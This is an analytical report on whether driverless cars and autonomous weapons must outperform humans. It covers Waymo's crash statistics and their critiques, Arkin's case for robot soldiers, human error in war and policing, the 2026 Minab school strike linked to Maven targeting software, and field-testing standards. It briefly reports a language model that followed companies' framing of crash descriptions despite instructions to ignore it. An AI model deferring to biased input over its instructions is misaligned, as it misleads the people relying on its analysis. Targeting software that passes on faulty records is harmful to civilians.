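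The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final principles to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The transport minister Justin Madders told MPs on 25 November that monitoring would continue once vehicles were in use (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The government planned to allow pilot schemes for driverless taxis from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Driverless Vehicles*, 2025).

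### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which it builds in four steps:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and counts a crash whoever was at fault. An injury to anybody involved counts, including people outside the Waymo car.
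2. It calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the regulator estimates that police never hear of 32% of them. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

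The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, as estimated by this method. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
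| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. But the intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, and a badly chosen human benchmark could shift all the figures in a row. The serious-injury figure is also less certain than its interval suggests, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the figure would fall from 95% to 90%.

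The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes, which can happen even to a car stopped at a red light, the reduction was only 48%. These crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The results have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo (2026) reported 82% reductions in both injury and airbag crashes at 220 million miles and again at 271 million.

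### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to give a statistically significant result. According to IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or about 22 per billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

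Any fatal crash that Waymo's method counts should be among the company's three crashes with serious injury or death. If all three were fatal, the record would be weak evidence, since drivers at the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, the chance of drivers at the human rate having so few would be under 2%, and most statisticians would accept the difference as real. The six fatal crashes expected at the human rate may also be too high a figure. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and fewer people die in crashes on slow roads.

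The data do not yet establish a large reduction in deaths, but the fall in serious injuries makes one likely, because most fatal crashes have the same causes as crashes that seriously injure people. However, injury data would not reveal a rare fault that nearly always kills.

### Criticisms and replies

Waymo analyses its own safety record, and some of its studies involve a commercial partner. Its main defence is that it publishes its mileage and identifies every crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the work. The IIHS study is the best check so far, because its researchers chose their own method. They did not correct for crashes that human drivers fail to report, and they counted any Waymo crash that might have been serious enough to include. They still found 68% fewer crashes, with an interval from 60% to 75%, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

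The IIHS study relies on mileage that Waymo reports itself, but the true distance would have to be under 16 million miles, rather than 50 million, to account for the whole difference. The researchers also made subjective judgements about which crashes to count. Those judgements have some support, because the federal data recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged too minor.

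Companies can also influence counts based on fault through the crash descriptions they write. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions and checked the results against separately coded data on where the vehicles had been hit. Those data showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. It tended to follow the companies' framing even when instructed to ignore it. Human readers may do the same, which is another reason to be wary of these counts.

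The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it depends on a model of how risk varies between streets. Using the broader benchmark, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes and 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the San Francisco area. Waymo now reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Anyone who quotes Waymo's San Francisco figure should mention how much it depends on the benchmark.

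Empty cars also make the driverless safety record look better. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but about half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. In Jang's data on driverless cars from several companies, 44% of crashes with an occupied driverless car injured someone, compared with 14% when the car was empty and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes.

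We can use these numbers to roughly test Waymo's 82% reduction. If all its crashes had injured people as often as those with someone in the car, it would have had about 56% more injury crashes, and the reduction would be 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would lower it to about 59%. That is a harsh test, since police do miss many human crashes, but the advantage is still large. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. That measure doesn't need a correction for unreported crashes either, so it is probably the most reliable of the headline figures.

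Critics also object that the average driver is too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues, whose results favour Waymo, caution that a driverless car can crash less often than people do and still not be safe. Waymo replies that comparison with the average shows how its service affects safety on real roads, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. The objection seems unlikely to reverse the result. If impaired and distracted people drive 5% of all miles, they would have to account for about 83% of human drivers' injury crashes for everyone else's crash rate to be as low as Waymo's.

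Drivers of newer cars are another harder baseline, because many of those cars have automatic braking and other aids. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because they are other people's demands that the company pay.

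Waymo's cars also drive in easier conditions than many people do. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that they keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. The published comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Because Waymo takes its human data from the same places, the comparison is reasonably fair for those places. It can't match the time of day because the mileage records are yearly averages. This may not favour the company, since 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. The record therefore provides a lot of evidence about driving on city streets in mild climates, but very little about driving on a motorway in a blizzard.

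The 82% describes Waymo's whole service, including the staff who help its cars remotely. When a car meets something confusing, it can request information from a person in an office. The company says that the car still does the driving, and cites an outside audit that found its remote-help programme in line with good industry practice. It makes no difference to a pedestrian whether software or an office worker prevented a crash, but the 82% would not apply to the same cars with fewer people on call.

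### Other companies

No other operator of driverless cars in America has published enough mileage for a comparable study. The federal regulator requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can count crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate. In the IIHS sample, Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 50 crashes serious enough to count, and Zoox had 10. Those totals include crashes of cars with a safety driver on board. Without mileage, they do not show whether either company's cars were safer than Waymo's or than human drivers.

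*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made an early comparison, using California records of crashes of every severity in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 of human Uber drivers, while Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after it began regular service. In ride-hail data that Cruise had published, however, the human rate was as high as 50.5. Cruise's cars therefore appeared to crash either about four times as often as human drivers or only slightly more often, depending on which human rate the analyst used. The comparison covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

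Jang compared the types of crash, which requires no mileage data, and so could include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas human drivers do each equally often. Without Waymo, the ratio was about a seventh, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from zero to nearly a half.

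This method cannot show that a company's cars are safe, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash far too often. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report its miles by month, place and type of operation. Such a rule would cost companies very little, since their cars already record every mile.

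## Whether outperforming people is enough to justify machines that use force

The case for driverless taxis rests on a record of injuring fewer people than human drivers would. The best-known case for autonomous weapons rests on the same comparison with soldiers, though no such record exists. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced they can behave better than soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he added that if robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers, there might be a moral imperative to use them, because fewer civilians would die.

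The argument has three premises:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war or attack the wrong people.
2. Testers can measure machines and people on the same task, and machines can do better at it.
3. Doing better than people is enough to justify using the machine.

Arkin has good evidence that soldiers often err, but much less for the other two premises.

### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gives six reasons for optimism. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. And a robot that works alongside soldiers could report their crimes,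 which might deter some of them.

Being expendable matters because it lets a robot use a higher firing threshold. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, so soldiers fire on weaker evidence than they would like. A robot scout can wait. With a threshold of 3, a robot using the ordinary camera described earlier would let half the attackers through but shoot only 13 in every 10,000 harmless people. That may be acceptable if the attackers can destroy only the robot. A robot sentry in front of a barracks gains much less from being expendable, because the attackers it lets through can kill the soldiers behind it.

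Several of Arkin's reasons are also reasons to give soldiers better equipment. A rifleman could use the radar and the combined data while still deciding whom to shoot. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) asked how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians, a question that doesn't assume a machine will make that decision. If soldiers with such aids would do nearly as well as a robot, comparing the robot with unaided soldiers overstates the case for it.

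Remote control already lets the crew of an armed drone sit far from the fighting and watch a target for hours. Yet Common Dreams (2013) reported that Larry Lewis found, in military data from Afghanistan for 2010 and 2011, that drone strikes were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft. President Obama had just said that conventional airpower was less precise than drones. Drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different missions, so the type of aircraft may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is evidence that safety from return fire and time to watch the target do not by themselves prevent mistakes.

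Arkin limits his claim more than many who cite him do. He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations and "not soon and not easily". He wants armies to introduce them gradually, alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. His laboratory, which the American army partly funded, had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he listed distinguishing combatants from civilians as one of the unsolved problems.

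### How often soldiers and police err

Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% thought they should treat all civilians as insurgents. Soldiers who were very angry or had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating someone.

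These answers support the claim that anger leads to abuse, and a robot without anger would presumably not kick anyone. But they provide little evidence about how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, because the survey covered only attitudes and deliberate mistreatment. Many civilians die because soldiers mistake them for fighters.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the American military, attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy of women and children, believing it was preventing an attack. Soldiers also mistake each other for the enemy, and friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003. The other half of the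 civilian casualties also matters for Arkin's argument, because many civilians die when a weapon hits its intended target and also kills people nearby. A machine that recognised targets perfectly could still kill civilians this way.

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an approaching airliner for an Iranian fighter. They shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The navy's inquiry concluded that the radar system had worked properly and that people under stress had misread its data to fit the attack they expected.

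The case supports Arkin, since software that acted on the recorded altitude would not have made that mistake. However, automated systems have made similar ones. Arkin lists the Patriot air defence system among existing autonomous systems, and in 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired and killed the jet's two airmen.

The same bias appeared in the American air war in Iraq and Syria. The reporter Azmat Khan obtained the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, and told Democracy Now! (2021) that confirmation bias was the main reason people mistook civilians for combatants. In *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*, she describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi. Observers had seen a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position, and a later review found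 the object was a child, who died in the strike.

Police make mistakes both in aiming and in deciding whether to fire. In an evaluation of firearms training in New York, Rostker and colleagues (2008) found that officers hit their target with 18% of their shots in gunfights, and with 30% when nobody shot back. A robot could easily aim better, but aim has nothing to do with whether an officer should have fired. *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department* (Fachner and Carter, 2015) examined nearly 400 shootings. About 15% of the suspects were unarmed, and in about half of those cases, or roughly one shooting in fourteen overall, an officer had mistaken an object such as a phone, or a movement such as a tug at a waistband, for a threat.

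### Why these records give no error rate

All of these sources start from cases in which somebody used force. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), one of the largest reviews, analysed more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of operations and found that each followed at least one of 12 pathways to harm. That finding is useful for preventing such incidents, but the review can't be used to calculate an error rate. The error rate is the number of harmless people shot divided by the number encountered, and the review doesn't include encounters in which a soldier recognised someone as harmless, such as a farmer in a ditch, and didn't shoot.

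The missing number could reverse any comparison. Soldiers who shot 20 harmless people in a district in a year would have an error rate of one in 1,000 if they met 20,000 harmless people, and one in 100,000 if they met 2 million. The records of the shootings would be the same in both cases. The sentry with the better camera and a threshold of 3, which shoots 13 harmless people in 10,000, would be slightly worse than the soldiers in the first case and 130 times worse in the second.

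Even the number of errors is uncertain. Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Common Dreams (2017) reported that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. A drone that killed civilians at ten times the official rate for crewed strikes might therefore be three times safer than those strikes actually were. The New York Times found in 2021 that the military's count of 1,417 civilian deaths in the campaign was far too low, partly because officials had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation.

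The one-in-five figure comes closer to a rate than most such figures do, because it includes strikes that harmed nobody. But it gives the share of strikes that killed civilians, not the share of civilians seen from the air whom the coalition attacked. It also combines mistaken targets with harm to bystanders, and the sites may not be typical of the whole war.

Arkin cites one statistic about soldiers withholding force, but it concerns legitimate targets. S.L.A. Marshall, an army historian, reported after the Second World War that only 15% of infantrymen in one group had fired at the enemy in an engagement, though 80% had the chance. Historians have since doubted whether he collected the data to support this figure. If he was right, soldiers' most common error was failing to fire, and robots that fired whenever their rules allowed would kill far more people than soldiers do, even if a smaller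 share of the dead were civilians.

Shooting simulators avoid the problem because the researchers choose how many harmless people appear. For *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues showed police officers and members of the public pictures of men holding either a gun or something like a phone. Participants had less than a second to press a button for "shoot" or "don't shoot", and officers distinguished armed men from unarmed men better than the public did. A machine could take the same test, but the error rates apply only to the test, partly because half the men in the pictures were armed. The officers also could not take cover, shout a warning or wait, which are the main ways real officers avoid shooting people.

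Human error rates also change. Soldiers in Afghanistan sometimes fired at drivers or pedestrians who came too close to a convoy or checkpoint and did not heed warnings, which is close to the job an autonomous sentry would do. According to *Recounting the Dead*, civilian casualties from such incidents fell by 50% after commanders issued new directives. Other things may have changed at the same time, but if the directives were responsible, they had the same effect as replacing the soldiers with machines that caused half as many casualties. A manufacturer that compares its sentry with badly led soldiers therefore sets too low a standard.

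### Comparing people with the machine and people without it

Even if researchers counted every encounter, the philosopher Nathan Wood would still object to comparing machines with soldiers. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he argues that a weapon has no single reliability score from 0 to 1. Even a rifle's tendency to jam depends on who is using it and whether it is in a forest, a swamp or a sandy desert. A trained marine in the desert keeps sand out of the mechanism and clears it when it gets in. He thinks the right question is whether a weapon is reliable for a given user performing a given task.

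Wood then argues that a weapon is reliable only if people can predict what it will do, and that how well they can predict it depends on what they know. A dog's owner, for example, can foresee what it will do when a stranger cannot. Missiles that home in on radar transmitters usually fly towards the strongest signal, whether it is military or civilian. Suppose a commander fires one where both kinds are present and it destroys a civilian transmitter. Wood thinks nobody should have used the missile there, but does not regard it as unreliable, because it did what anyone who understood it would have expected.

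An autonomous weapon needs people to repair it, load it, update its software and respond when an enemy jams it. Their skill affects what it hits, so Wood concludes that analysts should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones.

His comparison can change whether a machine is judged safer than people. Imagine that riflemen at a fence shoot 50 of every 10,000 harmless people who approach. The sentry with the better camera shoots 13 if its crew sets the threshold at 3, but 228 if a nervous crew lowers it to 2. In a laboratory with the correct setting, the sentry shoots about a quarter as many harmless people as the riflemen do. If one crew in five lowers the threshold, the average over all crews is 56, and the army would have been better off keeping the riflemen. If only one crew in ten does so, the average is about 35, and the sentry is safer. The army cannot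 learn how often crews lower the threshold without testing ordinary crews, preferably when they are tired.

Wood uses the point mainly against critics who want to reject autonomous weapons as unreliable in general, but it also works against manufacturers. A company can attribute each mistaken shot to misuse by an untrained crew, and on Wood's definition the weapon may have been reliable. But when people with the weapon are compared with people without it, foreseeable misuse counts against fielding the weapon, whoever is to blame.

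Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding why the person is acting that way, which the organisation thought robots could never do. Arkin replies that a robot does not need all of a person's moral abilities if it works only in narrow conditions. That is convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but much less so for one guarding a village fence, where a soldier may recognise a shepherd, call out to him or send someone to talk to him. Comparing robots and soldiers only on their decisions to shoot leaves out these ways of avoiding that decision.

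### Human standards in military testing

The American military tests people before it trusts them with weapons, and the Department of Defense's nonbinding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends using "human performance standards" as benchmarks for autonomous systems. Testers would take the proficiency standards operators must meet, measure how well people perform each task, and check whether the system matches or exceeds them in similar missions.

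It pairs this with task-by-task certification. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks, set measures such as accuracy, time and safety for each, and certify the system only for the tasks it has mastered, much as a trainee pilot earns one qualification after another. An armed sentry might earn approval to detect and track people long before it earns approval to fire.

The guidebook lists several limits of its method. The method assumes that human standards exist and are relevant to the machine's job, which may not be true. Some standards are subjective, and experts may interpret them differently. Measures of human performance may also be hard to adapt to abilities that people do not have. The tools for applying the method were still in development.

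Tests for people also leave out whatever people can already be trusted to do. An American infantryman qualifies with a rifle by hitting at least 23 of 40 targets. Every figure on the range is there to be shot, because the army assumes that a recruit can tell a target from a passing child. A machine could hit all 40 without having that ability. Adding 40 harmless figures would not help much, since even if the machine shot none of them, the rule of three would rule out only error rates above about 7%. Human standards are a good way to decide which tasks to test, and a machine that fails them is clearly not ready, but passing them is weak evidence that a machine is ready.

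### What software contributed to targeting in 2026

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used software extensively in choosing targets, though nobody has reported that the software attacked on its own. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and recommends targets, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

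Accounts of the strike's cause differ. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who compile target lists for missing new walls and a separate entrance that were visible in satellite images. He thought AI would probably have caught the mistake. In October, Bloomberg's sources gave the software a larger role. According to a summary by EconoTimes (2026), they said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended it as a target, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. The New Arab (2026) reported that, according to CNN's sources, the targeting platform carried alerts to recheck old intelligence, but officials had ignored them for the sake of speed. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late October.

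According to every account that discusses the underlying records, the records were wrong before anyone used them to plan the strike. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven passed the mistake on, and people approved it. The strike therefore cannot serve as an example of machine error or of purely human error in Arkin's comparison. But it weakens his hope that machines will avoid scenario fulfilment, because software that starts from a record calling a school a military base has an error like the Vincennes crew's false belief built into its data.

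In Wood's comparison, the deaths count against people using Maven. Judging Maven fairly would also require the number of bad targets it helped staff reject, which nobody has published. Analysts would need to count strikes as well as errors, because the software reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If a system halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, wrongful strikes rise by 50%. Arkin's claim that better machines save civilians holds only if those machines do not lead armies to attack much more often.

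Requiring a person's approval does not establish what the machine contributed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not be enough to ensure human control.

### Reasons to demand a margin

Someone who accepts that an autonomous sentry shoots fewer harmless people than riflemen do might still want it to be several times better than them before an army uses it. People commonly give four reasons for this, and not all of them support requiring a lower error rate.

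A fault in shared software can make every machine err at once, as when an unusual dust confuses a fleet of drones. A planner who counts only expected deaths would not require an extra safety margin for this. But under the steeper Dutch limit for industrial accidents, a fault that causes 1,000 wrongful strikes at once would have to be a million times rarer than a single wrongful strike. The fleet's average error rate would then have to be a thousandth of the soldiers' rate.

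Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, since one wrong entry in a target database can mislead every officer who uses it. A lower average error rate makes a fleet-wide failure less likely but no smaller. Limiting how many machines run the same software at once would make such a failure smaller, so it is probably a better remedy than requiring machines to outperform people by an extreme margin.

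Machines also make errors that no person would make. Local people know not to run near a fence because a tired sentry might shoot them, but they cannot know that a certain pattern on a coat makes a machine mistake it for a rifle. When civilians in war zones raise their hands, slow down at a checkpoint or carry a white flag, they rely on knowing how soldiers are likely to react. Arkin could answer that the girls with sickles could not have foreseen their danger either, and that the harm to a victim is the same whatever the cause. He would be right about the harm, but unfamiliar errors are harder for civilians to avoid and for testers to look for, so they justify broader testing even if they do not justify a lower tolerable error rate.

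A more philosophical objection concerns responsibility. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the act, or the commander, who could not control it, and meaningless to punish the machine. Arkin holds that a human must always bear the responsibility. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Vincent Müller, who opposes a ban, argues that manufacturers and users should follow legal standards that make it possible to assign responsibility, and that the weapons should meet special standards of reliability.

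The human record on accountability is less reassuring than the objection assumes. None of the failed strikes that Khan described in her article led to a finding of wrongdoing, although people had chosen every target. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) opens with three more cases: 42 people killed in a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, dozens of women and children in Syria in 2019, and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The military described the hospital strike as a mistake and any civilian deaths in the Syrian one as accidental. In any case, making a sentry five times safer doesn't settle who answers for the people it still kills. Requiring a responsible officer to be named before the sentry is switched on would do more to settle that.

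The remaining reason is that a machine can reduce total harm while moving it onto different people. In this invented example, 10,000 harmless people approach a fence, and 500 of them are shepherds with long sticks:

| Who guards the fence | Shepherds shot, of 500 | Others shot, of 9,500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riflemen | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Autonomous sentry | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The sentry halves the number of people shot, but a shepherd's risk of being shot is eight times higher. Harm can also move from soldiers to civilians. An army might replace riflemen with a sentry, even though it shoots more shepherds, because it saves enough soldiers to lower total casualties.

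Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, consider this question more important than responsibility. They defend the use of killer robots but reject the usual argument for it, which only adds up the lives saved. In just war theory, a person's right not to be killed does not disappear because killing that person would save two others. Their test is whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly, and they think some robots could pass it. The fairest redistribution is the one Arkin hopes for, in which robots take risks on behalf of civilians, because it moves the danger from people to machines.

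To meet this objection, each group needs its own limit, because the sentry could do much better than people overall and still leave the shepherds worse off. Separate limits make testing longer. Showing that the sentry shoots at most one shepherd in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters with shepherds in which it shoots none of them. If shepherds are only 5% of the people who pass, that means 600,000 encounters in all, though testers could reduce that number by recruiting volunteers to carry sticks as the shepherds do.

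### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys on this question mostly concern cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones, so nobody compared the two directly. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated equally. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about one hundredth of the current level.

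Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants and also found that people demanded extremely high safety. They gave two explanations. People distrust algorithms more than they distrust other people, and most drivers think they are better than average, so a self-driving car that only beats the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

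Attitudes to weapons depend less on error rates. Ipsos polled people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and reported in 2021 that 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. In an earlier Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, an objection that no margin of safety would satisfy. The campaign paid for the polls and wants a ban, but the majority is too large for its sponsorship alone to explain.

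The surveys show what people would tolerate, which is not necessarily the right standard. Nearly everyone believes they drive better than average, and that belief is a poor basis for regulation. Respondents are also seldom the people at risk, and a shepherd living near an armed sentry might see it differently from a voter in the country that owns it. Public reactions still have practical effects. Albergotti points out that single accidents ended the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise, and he expects people to judge deaths caused by automation differently from those caused by soldiers, even if autonomous weapons prove safer overall.

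The main objection to any requirement that machines be safer than people by a margin is that waiting for a better machine leads to more deaths, as RAND argued about cars. This is true only if the machine already available is safer than the people it would replace.

Nobody can yet be sure that an armed machine outperforms people, and this uncertainty is the best reason to require a margin. Suppose the best estimate is that riflemen shoot 20 of every 10,000 harmless people they encounter, but the true number could plausibly be as low as four. An army can then be confident that a robot sentry is an improvement only if tests show that it shoots fewer than four, less than a fifth of the estimate. This margin is justified even if a machine's errors are no worse than a soldier's. It would shrink if armies recorded the encounters in which their soldiers did not fire.

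## What field testing in uncontrolled conditions should show

Armies could collect those records only where soldiers and machines work, because in a laboratory the researchers choose who walks past. A field test is a trial in conditions the testers do not control. The weather changes, passers-by go where they like, and nobody knows beforehand what the machine will meet.

Field tests are mainly useful for finding what the organisers of controlled trials missed, and for checking whether the machine behaves as those trials predicted. Controlled trials are safer and can repeat a rare event a thousand times, but they contain little that the organisers did not think of. In a simulation, engineers choose every object and how the sensors react to it. On a closed track, the car and the rain are real, but the testers decide when a dummy steps into the road. A military exercise puts real units on real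 ground, and the opposing side may improvise, but everyone involved knows it is an exercise and the organisers keep strangers out.

### What to measure

Field testing without failures is weak evidence of safety if nobody decided beforehand what the tests should show. Six results matter most, and testers can quantify each of them.

The conditions of the trial should match those of intended use. Suppose an autonomous sentry would shoot one in 10,000 of the harmless people it encounters in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. A trial with fog 1% of the time would measure an error rate of about 2 in 10,000. At a border post with fog 10% of the time, the rate would be about 11 in 10,000. Testers who record the weather at each encounter can correct for the difference, but only if the trial included enough fog to measure the error rate in those conditions.

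The machine should detect when it is outside its operating limits, meaning the places, weather and tasks it is approved for, and then stop or ask for help. Testers need their own instruments, such as a visibility meter beside the fence, to know when it has crossed a limit. They can then record how often the machine detected this, how quickly it reached a safe state and how often it stopped needlessly. A machine can also detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 because, on faster roads, they might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping, according to the company's filing with the federal regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps (NHTSA, 2026).

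The machine also has to behave safely around people who don't know a test is under way. Volunteers are a poor substitute because they are usually sober adults who follow instructions and know the gun is unloaded. Testers can compare how often the machine comes close to an error around each group. If it does so twice as often around passers-by, results from volunteers alone are too optimistic. Some failures around the public emerge only after release. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, when children may be crossing.

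Sensors and radio links rarely fail during a short trial, so testers should cause failures deliberately, when the crew does not expect them. They can cover a camera or cut the radio link, then record how often the machine reaches a safe state within a set time. The safe state differs between machines. A factory arm can stop moving, and a robotic sentry can hold its fire and call a soldier, but a drone that loses its link in flight still has to come down somewhere.

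The stop command needs trials of its own, at random times and while the machine is busy. Testers should record the slowest responses as well as the average. If a sentry fires two seconds after detecting someone, a stop command that takes three seconds may be too slow to prevent the shot, even if it never fails. Three thousand successful stops in a row would show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 fails.

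Finally, near-misses should be about as common as the developers predicted. If the prediction of 40 in 30,000 encounters for the sentry with the ordinary camera is right, the count will fall between 28 and 53 about 95% of the time. Sixty near-misses would be strong evidence that the prediction is wrong, in which case the error rate that developers derived from it would be wrong too. Twenty would also be a warning, because the testers may be missing some near-misses or the trial may be too easy. Testers should also count near-misses separately for each kind of person and situation, because the total can be normal even when there is a rare fault like the one with long tools.

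### Releasing a machine in stages

Nobody should learn how a new machine treats strangers by letting thousands of copies loose at once. Staged release increases exposure in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. For a driverless taxi, the steps and rules might look like this:

| Stage | Who drives | Rule for moving on | Rule for falling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software, in a virtual city | It handles every listed situation, and track tests match the simulator | Engineers fix the fault and rerun everything |
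| Silent running | A person; the software only records what it would have done | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement with the driver | A new kind of dangerous choice sends it back to simulation |
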